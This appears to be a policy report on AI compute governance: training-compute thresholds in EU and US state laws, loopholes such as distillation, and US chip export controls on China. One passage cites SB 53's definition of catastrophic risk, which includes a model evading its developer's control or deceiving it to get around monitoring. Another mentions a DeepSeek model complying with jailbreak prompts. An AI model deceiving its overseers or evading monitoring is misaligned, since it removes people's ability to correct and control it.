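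Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. The scandal explains the timing better than any new discovery about AI would, since researchers had been pointing out the gap since 2023. The rule does require data centres around the world to identify their largest customers and those customers' owners, which is most of what a safety regulator would need to ask for first. At present, data centres only have to check whether those customers or owners are from China or another embargoed country.

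## Legal duties triggered by training compute

The chip rule of November 2026 requires data centres to check for Chinese customers but places no duties on American developers. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that cover big developers of any nationality. Whether these laws apply depends mostly on how much compute was used to train a model. They place nearly all the work on developers and very little on the companies that make chips or rent them out.

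### Estimating the compute in a training run

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct each parameter then takes about four more.

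Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure, which is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26.

Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part goes into the formula. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

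The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they reached. Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to use a rough version of it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, which does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

People also disagree about which training to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main run, called pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute. The highest figure they knew of for a large model was about 14%. The EU and the three states decided to count later training too. That now looks like the better choice because reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, has grown. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart showed about as much compute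 going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training. The simple formula also leaves out the compute used to write answers during reinforcement learning, so outsiders will find the total harder to work out.

### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Over 10^26 | None | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | October 2023 to January 2025 |
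| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish safety plans and risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | The same | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | From January 2027 |
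| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | The same | Much the same as New York, with a yearly outside audit | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president collect information from industry. Developers had to report any current or planned training above the threshold, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what happened when testers tried to make it cause harm. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a much lower threshold, 10^23. The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity, which would have included cloud companies. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished the rule.

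Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can contest this by showing that the model's abilities are too limited to pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to examine models, restrict access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

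California's law, which New York and Illinois largely copied, sets two levels of duties. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information when releasing it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. A start-up with billions from investors but very little revenue could therefore train one of the world's largest models without taking on the additional duties.

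Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three states' laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every leading developer in the world.

### Developers report on themselves

Under the three state laws, a developer calculates its own compute total, decides whether the law applies, assesses its own model and writes the report. None of the laws requires a cloud provider or chipmaker to confirm any of this. Sastry and colleagues had proposed that clouds and developers both report large training runs so that a regulator could compare the two reports. Heim and Koessler likewise listed outside verification among the main advantages of measuring compute. Legislators adopted the compute threshold without such a check, though California came close to including one in SB 1047,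 which would have placed duties on operators of large clusters had the governor not vetoed it.

Without such a check, an outsider often can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, but thought the true figure could be between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. When Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This uncertainty matters little for Anthropic, which already published a safety plan voluntarily, but it would matter a lot for a developer that wanted to stay unnoticed.

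The EU has more power to check, but few people to do it. Days before enforcement began, its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Illinois gives the job to private auditors. Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage, the auditor sees unredacted documents, has no financial interest in the developer and gets the same fee whatever it finds. This improves on self-reporting, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own plan, which could be weak. A developer that claims to be under 10^26 operations doesn't have to hire an auditor.

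The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the heavier duties apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year.

### Why use compute as a first filter?

Regulators have to choose which models to examine before anybody knows what the models can do. Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best available way to make that choice. It takes almost no work to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts because they have to budget for the chips anyway. They can't easily cheat by using less compute, since with the same methods that gives a worse model. It is much easier to train a model to do badly on a particular test.

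Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming cheap H100 rental at $1.80 an hour. At that price, the run would cost about $126 million if the chips ran at 40% of full speed. Both figures are far below the $520 million that Sastry and colleagues' assumptions imply, so the estimated cost of reaching the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions used. The cost is also falling, since the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

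Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a weak measure of danger. More compute lowers a model's error rate, which usually means greater ability, which usually means more potential for harm, but each of these links is loose. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want to use the threshold only to select models for scrutiny, and to base the precautions a developer must take on tests of the model's abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should be used to select models for attention but not to settle whether a risk is acceptable.

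Other regulators also use crude filters like the compute threshold. The EU gives online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in Europe, although the risks don't jump at exactly that number. The AI laws mostly work the same way, and none of them makes a model illegal for exceeding the compute threshold.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in Ansari). Heim and Koessler replied that she had missed the purpose of thresholds, which serve as a first filter and don't need to measure risk accurately.

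Their reply covers only harmless models that exceed the threshold. In that case, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and the tests show that nothing is wrong. But a dangerous model that stays below the threshold may not be tested at all. The threshold can be crude as long as it seldom misses dangerous models, so the important question is how many now fall below it.

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far below every general threshold for risk in the table, yet its success helped to persuade members of Congress to seek tighter limits on the H20. It performed about as well as leading models trained with several times as much compute, which is the pattern that worried Hooker, although nobody has shown that V3 was catastrophically dangerous.

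### Ways under the threshold

Thresholds weaken mainly because algorithms improve. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take less than 10^25 after a little over two years at the slow rate, or after about seven months at the fast rate.

The paper warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a dangerous model could be trained on one consumer chip. A good gaming chip running for a year does very roughly 3 × 10^21 operations. Falling from 10^26 operations to that level would take nine to ten years at the slow rate and two and a half at the fast one. Neither rate is certain to last, and they differ so much that a legislator can't tell whether a threshold will be useful for one election cycle or several.

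Algorithmic progress happens whether or not anyone is trying to avoid the law. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos, who support thresholds, examine techniques a developer could use to deliberately get around them. In Ansari's summary, a developer could fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it has already trained, or apply more compute when people use the model.

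The three states have partly dealt with the first three by counting the original training run as well as later changes. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with because the small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's law as signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, but the amended version has no such clause. The AI Act's preamble includes compute spent on generating training data in the total, which may cover developers who distil their own models. It is less clear how the Act treats developers who distil a competitor's model.

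The biggest gap in these thresholds is that none of them counts the compute used to run a model after training. A reasoning model can work on a problem for much longer, or try it many times and keep the best answer, without any more training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By those estimates, a model right at the EU's threshold could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it might be as capable as a model above the American threshold without legally crossing it.

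A developer racing to build the world's most capable model will combine better algorithms with a huge training run, so it will still exceed the threshold. The developers who stay below it are those repeating what the leaders did a year or two earlier. Thresholds, like compute governance in general, therefore work better for detecting the first dangerous system than for preventing others from copying it.

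### How many models are over the thresholds?

| Threshold | Models counted | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 201 in mid-2025, with another 126 possible | None |
| 10^25 | 33 in mid-2025, with another 22 possible | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | 2 in mid-2025 and "a handful" in 2026 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by 2030 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's count, as The Stack reported it. The EU treats a model as general-purpose at 10^23, which brings lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The forecast for 10^25 is from GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The forecast for 10^26 is from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which gave a range of about 10 to 80 models for the start of 2027.

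The "handful" is Crowell & Moring's count from 2026, which is probably too low because developers now publish little about their training. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order. So no model known to exceed that threshold came out while the order was in force.

Regulators can lower a threshold to keep up with better algorithms, but it will then cover many more models. To match even the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, California would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to about 4 × 10^23 within five years, and a good share of the 201 models already counted in 2025 would probably exceed that. If California keeps 10^26, the threshold may still cover 200 models by 2030, many of them unremarkable by then. Heim and Koessler see reasons both to raise and to lower thresholds,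 and suggest adding other tests, such as a model's measured abilities or its number of users.

The Commission must update the EU's threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. In February 2026 it listed a review among its priorities, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April experts and European governments had urged a change, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify a new definition, so the lack of a check by cloud providers may come up again.

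### Challenges in court

The reporting duty Biden imposed was open to legal challenge. Critics said the Defense Production Act existed to secure supplies for national defence and gave the president no general power to supervise AI companies. Supporters answered that the government had long used the Act to survey industries that matter to defence. Trump revoked the duty before a court had settled the dispute.

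One objection to the state laws is that they violate freedom of speech by forcing companies to publish statements about a politically disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they moderated content. SB 53 may be easier to defend, since it mostly requires developers to describe their own safety practices and lets them choose the wording. A second objection, that three states are in effect regulating the whole country, is unlikely to succeed on its own, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

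The federal government is the more serious opponent. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. Congress could override the state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. No court appears to have blocked any of the three laws so far.

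### Did safety advocates shape these laws?

The evidence that safety advocates had influence is stronger for the reporting duties in Biden's executive order than for any of the chip rules. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was a leading force behind these duties, and RAND confirmed that its staff had helped with the drafting. RAND has also long worked for the American military, so its involvement doesn't show that fear of an AI catastrophe was the only motive.

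California's record is clearer because the state's official bill analyses list the groups that sponsored a bill, called its "source". The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three for SB 53: Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety; the Secure AI Project, which works on catastrophic risks; and Economic Security California Action, an economic campaign group. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

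California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as an incident the developer must report. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

But the advocates got much less than they had asked for. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law mainly made an existing practice compulsory and punished false statements. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original law gave the heavier duties to any company that had spent over $100 million on compute to train its largest models, which would have covered a rich start-up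 with no sales. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this threshold with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

Safety advocates have therefore probably had more influence over thresholds than over any other instrument, but thresholds are also easy for the industry to accept. Reporting on a finished model costs a large developer very little, and neither Nvidia nor any cloud company has to refuse a customer. The US government has the power to order such refusals, but it has dropped even the threshold. Crowell & Moring note that the Trump administration's voluntary scheme for the most advanced models sets no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

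## Whether keeping chips from China makes AI safer

Anthropic endorsed California's threshold law and wants the US government to keep advanced chips out of China. It presents both as ways to make AI safer. People who worry about AI catastrophe have argued about chip controls since the first ones in 2022. The officials behind those controls gave military reasons, but the controls could make AI safer whatever their purpose, so the dispute is mostly about their effects.

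### The argument for controls

Supporters reason in roughly four steps:

1. Chinese developers who can't get enough chips improve their models more slowly.
2. American developers' lead over them grows.
3. A developer with a long lead can afford to test a model for longer before releasing it, and its government can regulate it without fearing that China will pull ahead.
4. Only a few companies can then build the most powerful models, and one government can supervise them because they are all in one country.

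Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls, together with measures against the copying of American models, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company expects that a close race would push companies to release models without proper checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China about safety would go best if the United States had a large advantage. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that even a lead of a few months could matter if progress at the leading developers becomes much faster.

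Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests using a common trick for defeating safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. China does have a compulsory registration system, which Lawfare says requires developers to document their training data and pass tests covering 31 risks. But these are tests of content, which China also vets in films and books.

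### The argument against

Opponents think controls make the AI race worse. A government that believes a rival is holding it back has a reason to spend more on AI and cut corners on safety. It will also be less inclined to trust that rival in the negotiations that any international limit on AI would need. Controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, and if Huawei succeeds, the United States loses a point of control it might have wanted later. Keeping chips from China also would not protect anyone if an American company built a system it couldn't control.

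There is some evidence that chip policy escalated the dispute between the United States and China in 2025, although tariffs started that round. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how China restricted several rare-earth metals after President Trump's tariffs that April. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped all rare-earth exports to every country. The United States later let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, partly in return for magnets.

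On Chinese self-sufficiency, Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. The controls therefore did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, but they probably did give Huawei customers, since Chinese developers had mostly bought Nvidia's chips while they could.

Most of these claims are empirical. Researchers can use chip counts and test scores to estimate how far a shortage slows Chinese developers, and Huawei's output to estimate how quickly China is replacing Nvidia. How American companies would behave with a long lead is also an empirical question, but nobody can observe the answer until they have one. Whether it is better for the United States to control the most powerful AI than to share control with China is a value judgement. The claim that the controls don't restrict American developers needs no data, because the controls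 are rules about exports.

### Should anyone call it AI safety?

Zilan Qian's post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" argued that Americans who equate export controls with AI safety damage safety work in China and elsewhere, according to a reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*. She gave examples of American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls, or assumed that they would support it. Qian quoted the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

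Qian's opponent accepts the examples but blames them on a bad argument: everyone wants to avoid extinction, and controls make extinction less likely by limiting who has powerful AI, so everyone should support controls. This leaves out who gets to keep the chips. Controls create "winners and losers", and a Chinese researcher has no reason to support controls that put China on the losing side. The opponent still thinks controls reduce the risk of extinction and so count as safety work.

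The reply then ranks controls combined with talks as the best policy, controls alone as second best and talks alone as the worst. It compares the combination to nuclear policy, where governments try to stop weapons spreading while also cooperating on the safety of power stations. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty giving them up in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology, while China has not agreed to the chip controls and gets nothing in exchange for them.

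The reply also concedes that the controls hamper talks, and that stopping China from building today's leading models hampers them unnecessarily, because those models seem well short of dangerous. It suggests selling China no chips but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. This is close to what Egan and Heim wanted in 2023. The American rule of November 2026 goes in the opposite direction.

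Some effective altruists had been harsher. After the 2022 controls, one wrote on the movement's forum that American policymakers wanted to hold back Chinese technology, not to pause AI, and that their aims would eventually diverge from those of people who wanted a pause. Another called export controls a declaration of hostility and the worst possible policy for anyone who wanted to prevent an arms race. In 2023 a forum user complained to the Center for AI Safety that its newsletter encouraged a mindset of conflict with China, and the centre replied that it avoided recommending a race. When Trump loosened the controls, another user, alesziegler, asked whether this was really bad for humanity and found the usual arguments unconvincing. One suggestion on the forum was to negotiate with China first and impose controls only if it refused an agreement, which would at least give China a way to get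 them lifted.

The best-known exchange about language followed the end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the decision in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), arguing that if the government put winning the race first, it should "try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found this bizarre. He thought people in AI safety often spotted a slippery slope and then got annoyed with anyone who failed to slide down it. He told the old joke about an engineer at the guillotine who, after the blade has stuck and spared two others, explains what is wrong with it. Ngo asked why anyone who wanted international cooperation would correct a government that was racing badly.

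A commenter called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz, who believes that nobody should be building superintelligence soon. In orthonormal's reading, Mowshowitz was only showing people who want to win the AI race that they should want chip controls too. That reasoning is fair, but an official who accepts it gains a better plan for racing and no new reason to stop. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, welcomed American blunders that slowed AI down, and preferred three more years before superintelligence to a slim chance that American companies would handle it better. Ruthenis took more seriously the argument that keeping the hardware in Western hands might make a future ban on superintelligence research easier to enforce.

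### Scott Alexander's sums

Scott Alexander, whose blog has many readers in the AI safety movement, cited America's lead in chips to argue against the claim that safety laws would make it lose to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years.

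He then estimated the cost of complying with safety laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He estimated that testing would cost $25 million and that training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would raise this to about 1%, and he added another 1% for future rules. With costs 2% higher, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best could train one about 9.8 times the size.

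Chip sales make a far bigger difference. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much more compute the United States than China would add in 2026:

| What happens to chip exports | American additions compared with China's |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 times as much |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 times as much |
| The US allows sales of the chip then under discussion | About twice as much |

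Alexander therefore thought it odd that some people who called safety laws a gift to China, such as David Sacks, were relaxed about selling chips to China.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply from another blog, argues that the laws would slow companies down more than their direct cost suggests. Its example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department but slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. The reply also doubts Alexander's assumption that China is content to follow, because the head of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence, and because Beijing can change its priorities quickly. The two writers mostly agree on chips, and the reply calls embargoes "probably good, even though it helps Huawei".

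The projection for open sales has not come true, because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200 when Trump allowed its sale. A larger problem is that Alexander's calculations cover only cheap precautions. A developer that delays its next model by six months mainly loses time, which shortens its lead by six months. His argument shows that America can keep its lead with SB 53 in force, but not that it can do so if it slows down.

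### Anthropic's position

No AI company has argued for the controls more insistently than Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, the result would be a "bipolar world", in which China might put more of its AI into military use and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead a "unipolar world", at least for a while. He wrote that the goal was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine.

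Chhabra (2025), the former White House official, told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf in December 2025 that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. At Davos in 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, compared selling chips to China with giving nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

This is partly a safety position, since *2028* argues that a close race makes developers careless. But Amodei's 2025 essay hardly uses that argument. The essay is about which governments will be powerful, so its case resembles the one officials made in 2022.

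The controls also suit Anthropic's business. They hold back Chinese developers, whose models are cheaper and often free to download, and leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic, one of the largest. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distilling American models through fake accounts is illegal, which would protect both the country's lead and Anthropic's product.

Criticism grew in September 2026, when Amodei called for both slower AI development and tighter chip controls in the same essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*,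 agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had shown it. Bauschard also found a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his assumption that the United States will control it.

A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Anthropic has given up some paying customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they are based. Its call for a general slowdown is weaker evidence that it is sincere, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt the leading company least.

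### What Chinese researchers and officials say

China's commerce ministry responded with hostility to the September essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Under the essay's proposals, Washington would sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking machines and would crack down on smuggling and remote access. China would find it hard to accept a joint slowdown that comes with a plan to keep it permanently behind.

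Chinese specialists tend to be more measured. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) that Americans increasingly see the competition as a matter of national security and less as one of innovation. Xiao warns that barriers raised in the name of security could stifle AI development around the world. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and Western researchers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he discussed cooperation through shared red lines, common methods of managing risk and plans for emergencies, none of which requires either country to hand over technology. On the American side, RAND similarly considers talks on non-technical subjects less likely to help Chinese developers than talks on technical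 ones.

The controls have not ended Chinese interest in safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. In February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, China launched a network of institutions as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes an influential WeChat account that faithfully summarised an essay by Amodei and called him "gentle and elegant", even though the essay treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat.

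This counts against the claim that controls make cooperation impossible. The controls may still do harm, since talks might have gone further without them. The readers of a technology blog are also not the officials who negotiate treaties. Chinese researchers' public statements may not reflect what they think, because a scholar at a state university would take a risk by supporting American sanctions.

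### The gap in chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers owned about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined at the end of 2025. Counting smuggled chips lowers the ratio to roughly 9 to 1, which is close to Alexander's figure. Counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower it further.

The gap in computing power between the US and China will probably grow for a while. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another study it cites, American developers will have about 11 times as much compute as Chinese developers if the US government tightens export controls. Anthropic chose these figures to support its case, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's findings.

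Chinese executives say the chip shortage hurts. Liang of DeepSeek has called access to chips his biggest barrier. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China would be "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy more chips, so they may exaggerate. But their complaints are more believable because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who tend to say the controls are futile.

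### The gap in models

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

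Three months is surprisingly little for a country with about a tenth of the chips. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would then have to wait until the requirement had fallen tenfold:

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

If both sides also tripled their compute every year, the wait would fall to about 11 months. On the same assumptions, a developer three months behind would have somewhere between half and three-quarters of the leader's compute.

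Several things could explain the difference. A country's total compute doesn't determine how much goes into its best model, because a developer with few chips can put a larger share of them into one large training run and a smaller share into experiments or serving customers. Chinese developers are also talented and can read published research. Anthropic considers smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation the most important explanations.

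Critics of the controls take the small gap as a sign that chips no longer matter very much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers now gain a lot from better algorithms and designs, that smuggling is hard to stop, and that a country can benefit from spreading cheaper models widely even if it doesn't have the best one. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser also think export controls can't stop the most advanced AI from spreading.

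DeepSeek is Chatham House's main example, but an imperfect one. Amodei cites reports that the company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in early 2025, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American developer had. Anthropic also argues that better algorithms depend on compute, because researchers find them by running experiments.

Chatham House would combine export controls with compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on what people can ask the most advanced models to do. A rival would find it harder to evade all of these than any one of them. But a threshold in American law doesn't bind a developer in Beijing, so the combination would do more about misuse of American models than about Chinese models.

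The small gap doesn't settle what the controls achieved, mainly because nobody knows how China would have done if it had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022. Its developers might have drawn level or gone ahead, or they might be where they are now, but with a weaker Huawei. The controls have also never been fully in force, since Nvidia legally sold the H800 for a year and the H20 for longer, and the rule on renting chips abroad dates only from last month. Benchmarks compare the best models on public sale, so they miss stronger ones that American developers hold back, and they don't measure how many customers a developer can serve.

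The same lag in months also means a larger difference in ability when AI improves faster. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, illustrates this. The group, known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, believes that compute decides the race, yet its scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028.

The small gap between American and Chinese models weakens the safety argument in one respect, whatever the controls have prevented. Supporters say a long lead would give American developers time to be careful, but after four years of controls, the lead in publicly available models is about a quarter of the shortest one Anthropic hopes for.

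### Has anyone used the lead to slow down?

The clearest case of restraint is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected partners so that they could repair their systems first. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A lead probably helped, because holding a model back protects nobody if a rival has already released an equally capable one. But Anthropic did not delay its own research.

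There is much less evidence of anyone slowing development. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading developers did not pause. Early in 2026, according to TIME, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out proposals for a law and described steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. One proposal would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model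 to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A 90-day wait is about as long as the whole American lead in public models, so a single delay could let Chinese developers catch up if they kept up their speed. They might slow down too, because those who learn from American models would have to wait longer for new ones to copy. Still, the risk of losing the lead is the most concrete safety argument for chip controls. Amodei wants American developers to slow down, and he wants to keep chips from China so that they can do it without losing their lead.

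The plan also depends on American companies slowing down for one another. Early in 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build a leading or nearly leading model. Keeping chips from China does not stop the American companies from competing with each other, and Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". So far the companies have agreed with each other in public, but no agreement binds them to wait.

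In 2026 the US government briefly used export controls on an American developer, restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the White House was worried about Mythos's hacking abilities, and that it imposed and lifted the controls abruptly. CEPA thought that officials had overstated the danger and that the episode gave foreign customers good reason to doubt American suppliers.

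## Proposals to use chips to slow or verify AI development worldwide

Amodei wants American developers to slow down together while the US government keeps advanced chips from China. Some other safety advocates propose a single worldwide limit on the size of AI that any developer may train, and would use the chip supply chain to catch anyone who exceeded it. This is the most ambitious form of compute governance, and it would place requirements on every firm in the chain.

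### What each firm would have to do

The basic method is the same one nuclear inspectors use to track uranium. Factories record how many AI chips they make, each chip gets an entry in an international register, and owners declare where their chips are. Inspectors then compare these records with the chips they can find. If factories have made a million chips, owners have scrapped 20,000 and inspectors can find 950,000, the missing 30,000 must be accounted for.

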